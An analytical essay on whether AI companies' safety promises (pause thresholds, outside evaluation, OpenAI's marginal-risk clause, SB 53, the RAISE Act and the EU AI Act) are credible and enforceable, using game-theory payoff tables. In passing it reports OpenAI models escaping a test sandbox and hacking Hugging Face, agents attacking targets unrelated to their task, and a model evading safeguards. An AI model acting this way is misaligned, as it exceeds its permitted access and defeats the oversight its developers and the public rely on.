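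Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it is 81-fold. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the example, that would be a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one.

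No available measurement is nearly that precise. In the autumn, METR estimated a factor of about 2 relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. In the same example, that range implies a gain of anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accordingly called it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, while agreeing that they posed a low catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The old burden of proof would have determined the response to such a disagreement, but the new one left that decision to Anthropic.

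On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on what it expected from future models. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The declaration is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would never admit to crossing a threshold. It is weaker evidence than it would have been under the 2025 policy, because by then declaring committed the company to much less. Anthropic no longer had to secure its weights against states, and it had removed its promise to pause.

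It isn't clear whether the declaration triggered the outside review in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic must get that review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers "highly capable" models, defined as models that cross the automated-research threshold. But one day before the declaration, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed that threshold. If only models that don't exist yet cross it, current models may not count as highly capable. Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications".

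The new definition is easier to defend than the new burden of proof. If a threshold is hard to measure, that is a reason to describe it better, perhaps to rely on forecasts, and to be more careful when the evidence is unclear. The change in the burden of proof instead allows less caution in such cases.

### Tripwires and outside measurement

Much of this ambiguity arises because companies started with the tests they could run. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests starting with the threat. He uses "tripwire capability" to mean a capability threshold tied to a serious risk of catastrophe. In his view, a good one has a plausible threat behind it, could lead to tens of billions of dollars or more in damage, requires safeguards that are hard to put in place, might arrive fairly soon, and is described specifically enough to guide the design of a decisive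 test.

He offers six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to develop far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, dramatically more cost-effective
- raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services
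- dramatically speeding up the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that people could in principle run and use within about a year. For persuasion, experts would try to use AI to change votes more cheaply than television advertising or canvassing does, and a randomised experiment would measure the result. Developers can then design tests that are easier to run, covering skills a model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that fails these easier tests very probably lacks the dangerous capability. If a model passes the limit eval, no harder practical test remains. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly, a rule that sets the burden of proof before anyone knows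 the results.

The main weakness of limit evals is the time they take. Anthropic's wet-lab trial was the kind of demanding study a limit eval calls for, and newer models overtook it. Karnofsky also acknowledges that the most realistic weapons experiment would be impractical because participants would have to make and release a weapon, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes. He adds that some research tasks take months to evaluate, and that even a model that passes every test in a controlled setting may not increase danger in the real world. He calls his list a sketch and leaves significant objections unanswered. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

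Another proposal is to let outsiders do the measuring. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much depends on access:

- For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, as well as on background trends. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the text.
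- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither.
- In November, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

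Anthropic said it made those redactions to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, and if so the problem is hard to fix, because detailed evidence that a company has learned to speed up its research would also help rivals do the same. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, and the November declaration relied on similar expectations. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic considers the threshold met but cannot check the forecasts behind that judgement.

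Regularly published figures would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside the company. But a figure becomes a trigger only when a company says what level it must not exceed and what happens if it does.

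Better access also doesn't give evaluators the power to decide whether a threshold has been met. METR could say that July's models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold, but under Anthropic's policy it is met only when the company says so. Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 deal gave an independent panel the authority to verify its trigger, but METR has no such authority over Anthropic.

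## Working out whether the promise would be kept when it falls due

When the trigger condition is met, the company has to decide again whether to make the sacrifice it promised. By then it has received much of the promise's benefit, such as good publicity and easier hiring, but most of the sacrifice still lies ahead. Outsiders can estimate in advance what the company will stand to gain or lose by keeping the promise.

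### Why a sincere promise can fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account of time inconsistency. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the sensible policy will be to protect them. So they build on the plain anyway, and the government then puts up levees. A law against building there would have prevented both the houses and the levees.

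Patents have the same structure. The promise of a patent encourages inventors to spend money on research. Once an invention exists, society gains most if anyone may copy it, so a government that reconsidered each patent at that point would withdraw it. Inventors would foresee this and invent less.

The problem arises in these examples even though the government is far-sighted and honest and its goals never change. It arises because the government's later decision can no longer affect what people did earlier in expectation of it. In the paper's two-period model, the problem disappears only if people's early choices don't depend on the policy they expect later, or don't affect the outcome.

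Like a government that promises patents to inventors, an AI company that promises to pause can benefit before it has to keep its promise. Engineers who care about safety may join because of the promise, and regulators may hold off on new rules. By the time the condition for pausing is met, the company has already had those benefits, so pausing can only protect future ones, for instance by keeping staff who would resign over a broken promise.

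Freedom to choose later can also hurt the party that has it. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, a government that chooses its inflation rate each period gets more inflation, and no less unemployment, than one that has to keep prices stable, because the public expects it to inflate. Likewise, a company gets little credit for a promise that everyone expects it to break, so a sincere company has a reason to want to be bound.

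Kydland and Prescott's result is only a partial comparison, because it holds even if nobody learns anything new between the promise and the decision. An AI company may learn a great deal in that time, and some of it may be a good reason to change course. An outsider can ask whether the company would want to escape the promise even if its view of the danger had stayed the same. If it would, new information can't fully explain why it wants to escape.

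Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can make its promise believable by giving up the freedom to break it, or by ensuring that it would lose something by breaking it. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can't withdraw, and union leaders who publicly rouse their members to expect a certain wage will lose support if they settle for less. Schelling also counted the "right" to be sued among a corporation's advantages, because it lets the corporation make promises that others can rely on.

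He also suggested dividing a large promise into small steps. If two parties each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may fear that the other will cheat. If they take turns making small gifts, neither risks much at a time. An AI company could use either method, by signing a contract with a penalty or by starting with a short pause and extending it if others join. A promise in a blog post is much weaker, because only embarrassment discourages the company from breaking it.

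### A keep-or-break test

These ideas reduce to a simple comparison. A company that acts on its own interests and values will keep its promise if

C < pF + R + V

where

- C is the cost of keeping the promise, including lost profits and lost ground to rivals
- pF is the expected penalty for breaking it, meaning the chance p of a penalty multiplied by its size F
- R is the cost of the reputation the company would lose, including staff who would leave
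- V is the value the company itself places on the safety gained.

Suppose a company has promised to pause for six months if a certain condition is met, and it has now been met. All the numbers here are invented. Pausing would cost the company $20 billion. Breaking the promise would cost it $4 billion in lost reputation and carry a 10% chance of a $1 billion penalty, an expected cost of $0.1 billion. Its leaders think pausing would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and they count a catastrophe as a $1 trillion loss, so they value the added safety at $10 billion. These reasons to pause total $14.1 billion, which is less than the $20 billion cost, so the company breaks its promise.

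The table changes one term at a time.

| Change | Cost of keeping | Penalty + reputation + safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $14.1 billion | Break |
| The pause costs $12 billion because rivals are further behind | $12 billion | $14.1 billion | Keep |
| The $1 billion penalty is certain | $20 billion | $15 billion | Break |
| The loss of reputation doubles | $20 billion | $18.1 billion | Break |
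| Leaders think the pause lowers the risk by two points | $20 billion | $24.1 billion | Keep |

Even a guaranteed $1 billion penalty makes little difference here, and the legal fines that companies now face for breaking their own frameworks are far smaller. The company's size matters more, because growth alone can lead a company to break a promise it made sincerely. If it had made the promise when a six-month pause would have cost only $2 billion, it could have meant it, and would have kept it at that size.

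The last row is the most worrying because the result depends on a belief that nobody can measure. Leaders who want to continue only have to persuade themselves that a pause would lower the risk by one point instead of two, much as they could read an ambiguous test result in their favor.

Anthropic's chief executive has made a promise that depends entirely on such a belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says he believes AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A company that truly believed AI could not be built safely would have a very strong reason to stop, so the promise is credible to that extent, but Anthropic would again be the one deciding whether the condition had been met.

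Past sacrifices give some idea of how much a company values safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. On that evidence, it would be a mistake to set V at zero or to assume that it will outweigh every cost.

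### What rivals change

In the example, the company would pause alone, which makes a pause expensive because customers can leave for a rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lone pause also improves safety less than a joint one, because a rival may soon build an equally dangerous model.

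Now suppose two similar companies, A and B, could pause together. A joint pause costs each of them only $8 billion, because neither loses customers to the other, and each values the safety gained at $25 billion. Pausing alone still costs a company $20 billion and brings safety it values at $10 billion. Its rival, which continues, gets the same $10 billion of safety and another $5 billion from new customers. The table shows each company's net gain compared with both continuing, leaving out penalties and reputation.

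| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: +$17 billion; B: +$17 billion | A: −$10 billion; B: +$15 billion |
| **A continues** | A: +$15 billion; B: −$10 billion | A: 0; B: 0 |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too ($17 billion against $15 billion). If B continues, A does better by continuing ($0 against a loss of $10 billion). Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both companies want the joint pause but each needs assurance that the other will pause. With these numbers, A should pause only if it is at least 83% sure that B will.

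The problem gets worse if the company that continues gains $12 billion from new customers instead of $5 billion. Its total is then $22 billion, more than the $17 billion from a joint pause. Each company now does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses, so both continue and get nothing, though both would have preferred to pause together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites Amanda Askell and colleagues, who describe the race to cut corners on safety in much the same way.

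Verification can solve the harder version. Suppose the gains and losses build up evenly over the six months, and each company would discover within a month that the other had continued, then resume work itself. Cheating would earn about $3.7 billion, one sixth of $22 billion, instead of the $17 billion from an honest joint pause. The honest company would lose about $1.7 billion instead of $10 billion.

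This is why a promise that depends on rivals can be more credible than an unconditional one. In the keep-or-break test, the company that promised to pause alone would have been $5.9 billion worse off keeping its word. Suppose it had instead promised to pause if its rival verifiably did. When that promise falls due, the rival has already paused, so keeping it costs $13 billion ($8 billion for the pause and $5 billion in customers it could have won). But the company also gains extra safety worth $15 billion and avoids $4.1 billion in penalties and lost reputation, so keeping its word leaves it $6.1 billion better off.

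A conditional promise has this advantage only if outsiders can observe whether the condition has been met. If only the company can judge whether its rivals have "really" paused, it can use the condition to get out of the promise. An unconditional promise also covers more situations, so it is more useful to the public when it is believable, which will mostly be when the company gives up little by keeping it.

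Some people inside these companies may think that pausing alone would make the world less safe, which would turn V negative. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it moves fast, and a 60% chance if a rival does. That company would have reason not to stop alone even if it cared only about safety. The reasoning is sound, but the estimates depend on the company's opinion of itself. As Felstead points out, every leading developer may think it is the careful one, and they can't all be right.

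### Whether someone will always defect

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. This is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise.

The obvious objection is that the condition will never be met. One critic told Scientific American that, China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down." There is some historical support for this objection. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

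The objection is stronger when more companies have to take part. If each company independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 11% for ten companies and 51% for three. A promise to pause once everybody else does therefore commits a company to very little. Anthropic's condition was less strict, since it required several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms.

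A company that refuses to join a slowdown also matters less if it is far behind. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's view that US companies can slow down by as much as their lead over China before Chinese projects that don't slow down overtake them. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a US-only slowdown could have some effect, but only for a short time.

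The lead might also last longer during a slowdown. Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of US models, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower US progress would leave them with weaker models to copy and less to steal. But Lifland, who writes for the same group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably require an agreement with China (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). If he is right, the objection is still serious for a long pause, which might matter most, even though it fails against modest slowdowns.

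Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, negotiate hard, and resume only if China refuses a deal, and then as slowly as the race allows. This resembles Schelling's small steps, and the payoff table shows why it can be attractive. If company A pauses for one month and resumes unless B joins, it risks about $1.7 billion. If B does join, the remaining five months of joint pause are worth about $14.2 billion to A. Going first is therefore worthwhile if it has at least a 12% chance of bringing B in, whereas a company that commits to the full six months needs to be 83% sure that its rival will join. The real odds are unknown, but a company has options between pausing alone for as long as it takes and waiting for everyone.

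US companies face a harder obstacle, which is that meeting the condition may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that each company can pause alone with little legal risk, but a formal agreement to pause could look like an output restriction. Verification, duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause more reliable, but would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. Safety might not count as a defence, since the Supreme Court rejected that argument when engineers used it to justify a ban on competitive bidding.

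A conditional promise can be meaningful, but a company gives up almost nothing by making one if it expects the condition not to be met. A better sign of sincerity is that the company is working to bring the condition about, for instance by opening itself to verification before its rivals do.

### What the calls for a slower pace committed anyone to

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies jointly called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. So far 1,386 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, have signed the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

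The statement commits none of its signers to slowing down, or even to helping build the tools. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved under the title *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, so they had no public reputation at stake. The statement also describes the payoff problem, noting that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

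The companies' leaders followed on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to its task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Within nine hours, according to Berkowitz, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, had all endorsed the essay or its central idea.

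Berkowitz describes it as the day "when industry moguls vowed to limit themselves". Their words support something much narrower.

| Speaker | What they said | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the July statement | The US government should support tools for pacing | Nothing |
| Amodei, for Anthropic | The industry must slow down | To give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever rivals do |
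| Altman, for OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | To give evaluators the same access |
| Musk, for SpaceX's AI business | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Hassabis, for Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | Nothing |

Amodei left the limits on progress to industry coordination, some of which would need the government's help. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver. Altman's post, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), says that pacing had been a main topic of recent discussions at OpenAI, but it promises only access for evaluators.

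Musk's endorsement is the weakest evidence of the three. Grech (2026) argues in *Dario Is Right* that Musk gave up nothing with those three words, and recalls that he also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Musk publicly launched his AI company, xAI, a few months after signing the letter. Grech also notes that when President Trump dismissed the essay's premise as a "sick conspiracy" two days later, neither Musk nor Altman publicly defended the position they had just taken.

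By the keep-or-break test, companies seem fairly likely to keep a promise to give evaluators access. Letting a few outsiders in is much easier than pausing, a company needn't wait for its rivals to do it, and outsiders will notice if it doesn't happen. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. He welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a White House accord signed later in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. A company can weaken even an easy promise by choosing which version of it to keep.

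Critics suspected that the September calls were strategic. An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, lists ways the leading companies might benefit from a slowdown. A slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The companies could also recover some of what they had spent on existing models, and would have a respectable explanation if progress stalled.

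The last of these looks less plausible now, since METR estimated in autumn that AI research was moving about twice as fast as before. The others are plausible, but a selfish motive doesn't show that a company will break its promise. That depends on when the company benefits. If it promises to slow down in order to stop a bill, its reason to keep the promise disappears when the bill fails. But if slower progress itself lets the company earn more from its existing models, the benefit lasts only as long as the slowdown, so self-interest supports keeping the promise.

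David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a blunter test in a September 12 post quoted by Berkowitz. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know that the calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture". That goes too far, because in the payoff table a sincere company also refuses to pause alone. But if a company does slow down alone, and gives something up by doing so, that is evidence against the most cynical interpretation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have since delayed training new models, though OpenAI did so only after a model had evaded its safeguards.

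By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a law would deny a company the gains from continuing while its rivals paused. According to Felstead, it would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring with each other.

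## Finding out who can change, waive or enforce the promise

A company that finds a promise too burdensome doesn't have to break it if it can rewrite it first. Before asking who would punish a breach, an outsider should therefore find out who may amend the text, how much notice they must give, and whether they can still amend it once the triggering scenario is near.

### Who can rewrite the text, and when

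AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can generally change them without outside approval. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI calls its framework "a living document". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a safety index in which the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines.

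California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers that took effect in January 2026, requires companies to disclose such changes, but only after making them. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a company has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose tests on March 1 show that a model has met a trigger. On a literal reading of the law, the company could drop the resulting duty on March 2, start using the model internally on March 3, and tell the public on April 1.

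A delay before weaker rules take effect would help. The US Constitution uses a delay to handle a similar conflict of interest. Members of Congress can vote themselves a raise, but they can't receive it until after the next House election. An AI company could likewise apply a weaker rule only to models it has not yet started training.

OpenAI expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) before any model reached the higher of its two main thresholds. A model at the lower threshold, High, could significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the higher threshold, Critical, could open a new route, and needs safeguards even during development. For Critical models, the framework's table of thresholds calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.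 The main text also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. Without that requirement, OpenAI could end the halt by writing a document. As of April 2025, it had not written the Critical standard.

OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it had determined that its upcoming Astra system might already have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The people drafting the new rule therefore knew which model it would affect first and could estimate what OpenAI would lose under a strict version. That doesn't prove bad faith, since somebody had to finish the missing standard, and a rewrite can make a rule stricter. An outsider can check the new version by comparing what it and the old one would require for Astra.

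A company can also keep a commitment's wording and change the people who apply it. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

An exit clause lets a company relax a duty without amending the promise. OpenAI's applies if another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability if it meets the conditions that Coggins and colleagues quote, including making a public announcement and keeping its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Google DeepMind also considers marginal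 risk when it judges its own releases.

Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is a fair reading, because the clause covers both thresholds, but the clause lets OpenAI weaken safeguards, not remove them. The clause is broader than Fortune's summary in one respect, because a rival only has to develop the dangerous system, not release it, even though an unreleased model adds much less to the public's risk.

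Much depends on OpenAI's judgement. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get dangerous help and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. But an attacker can try both models, and if the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the drop would raise the attacker's chance of success from 50.5% to 74.5%. OpenAI should then conclude that the overall risk would rise meaningfully, and leave its safeguards unchanged. However, OpenAI doesn't need anyone else to agree with its estimate, and a more convenient assumption about attackers would lead it to a different answer.

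The condition about staying ahead prevents two companies that obey the clause from lowering each other's safeguards indefinitely. A rival with the same clause couldn't respond to OpenAI by lowering its safeguards further, because it would have to be more protective than OpenAI and is already less so. But both companies could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer with a comparable model.

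OpenAI also has a less visible way to take rivals into account. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A high estimate of that baseline can justify weaker safeguards without anyone invoking the exit clause. OpenAI would then have to publish only its usual explanation of the release, which it may redact or summarise.

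### Boards, contracts and investors

The board of directors is the most obvious enforcer inside a company, but some boards must approve a decision while others only supervise the people who make it. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee only oversees the leadership's decisions. According to GovAI, if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because of a marginal-risk argument, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. GovAI thinks Anthropic could easily go further and require the board's approval before deploying any model above a set level of capability.

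Boards can have less power in practice than on paper. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

A contract gives someone outside the company a right to sue, which a published framework normally does not. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft that right. Some contracts can also weaken a safety duty, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

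Employment contracts matter because the staff who assess a model may be the only people who know that it has met a trigger. SB 53 forbids developers to silence these staff by contract or retaliate against them for reporting. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. Staff who face retaliation can sue, and the court can order the company to pay their legal fees. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

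Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important, so securities law is better at punishing false statements about a promise than breaches of it. A frank warning also gives the company some protection. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who bought shares after reading that would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which also postpones the disclosures that an offering requires.

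Those disclosures can be useful, since Anthropic declared in a prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. But shareholders often lose money when a company pauses, so few would sue to force a pause. Under California's SB 53, a fall in the value of a company's shares also does not count towards the $1 billion in damage that can make an incident catastrophic.

### What the attorneys general and the new laws can demand

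State attorneys general can act without having lost money. They had a say in OpenAI's restructuring, and they can use consumer-protection laws that don't depend on a company's safety framework.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated, as it was supposed to be. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. These are only allegations, and such laws are better suited to harm that has already happened than to a model that has just crossed a threshold.

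California, New York and the EU now have laws that deal with dangerous models directly.

**SB 53.** California's law puts its main duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must:

- write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, its capability thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors
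- review the framework at least once a year
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model
- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
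- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework

The law requires a company to follow what it wrote, but it doesn't require a pause or set a minimum level of safeguards. A company that wrote that it "will" pause is legally required to do so until it changes the text, but the state cannot enforce a pause if the company wrote only that it "may" pause.

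The document that contains the promise also matters. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework as well as its better-known Preparedness Framework. If a company uses one document to comply with the law, a promise that appears only in the other may be harder to enforce, though the ban on misleading statements could still cover it.

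California's duty to report AI incidents is narrow. KQED found that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers models that deceive their developer, except in tests designed to elicit deception. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer also called for a national law with a mechanism for pausing. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that the governor signed two bills in September that set standards for audits and independent assessments of AI systems.

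New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish safety protocols for frontier models that they develop, deploy or operate in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists other main provisions, including transparency reports and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but no duty to pause. Legislators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final version.

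The RAISE Act amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York may still end up with the stricter regime, because its Department of Financial Services has broad powers to write and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department could eventually use those powers to specify what a framework must contain.

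The EU AI Act imposes duties that apply whatever a company has promised, so a company can't remove them by rewriting its own policy. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act before proceeding, for instance by adding safeguards or withholding the model. This comes closest to a duty to pause, but the company defines "acceptable" and is the first to judge whether a model's risks meet that definition.

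The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can only sue for penalties and has no comparable power over a model.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
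| Duty to have a framework | Publish and follow one | Publish safety protocols | Write and follow one, for companies that sign the code |
| Duty to pause | Only if the company's own framework contains one | None among the main provisions | No automatic pause; code signatories may not proceed with a risk they judge unacceptable |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
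| Enforcer | California Attorney General | New York Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

The state laws may not last. A federal law could pre-empt SB 53, and the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

### The alleged breach of SB 53

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an early public accusation under SB 53, made in February 2026, the law's second month. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against a misaligned model that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to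 have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

The wording mostly favours the Midas Project. OpenAI's table for High cyber capability lists safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. Elsewhere, the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model reaches High in any main category. OpenAI can reasonably answer that the safeguards are meant to address the risk described beside them. Because the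 table ties the duty to internal deployment, a breach would also depend partly on how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model, not just on its release.

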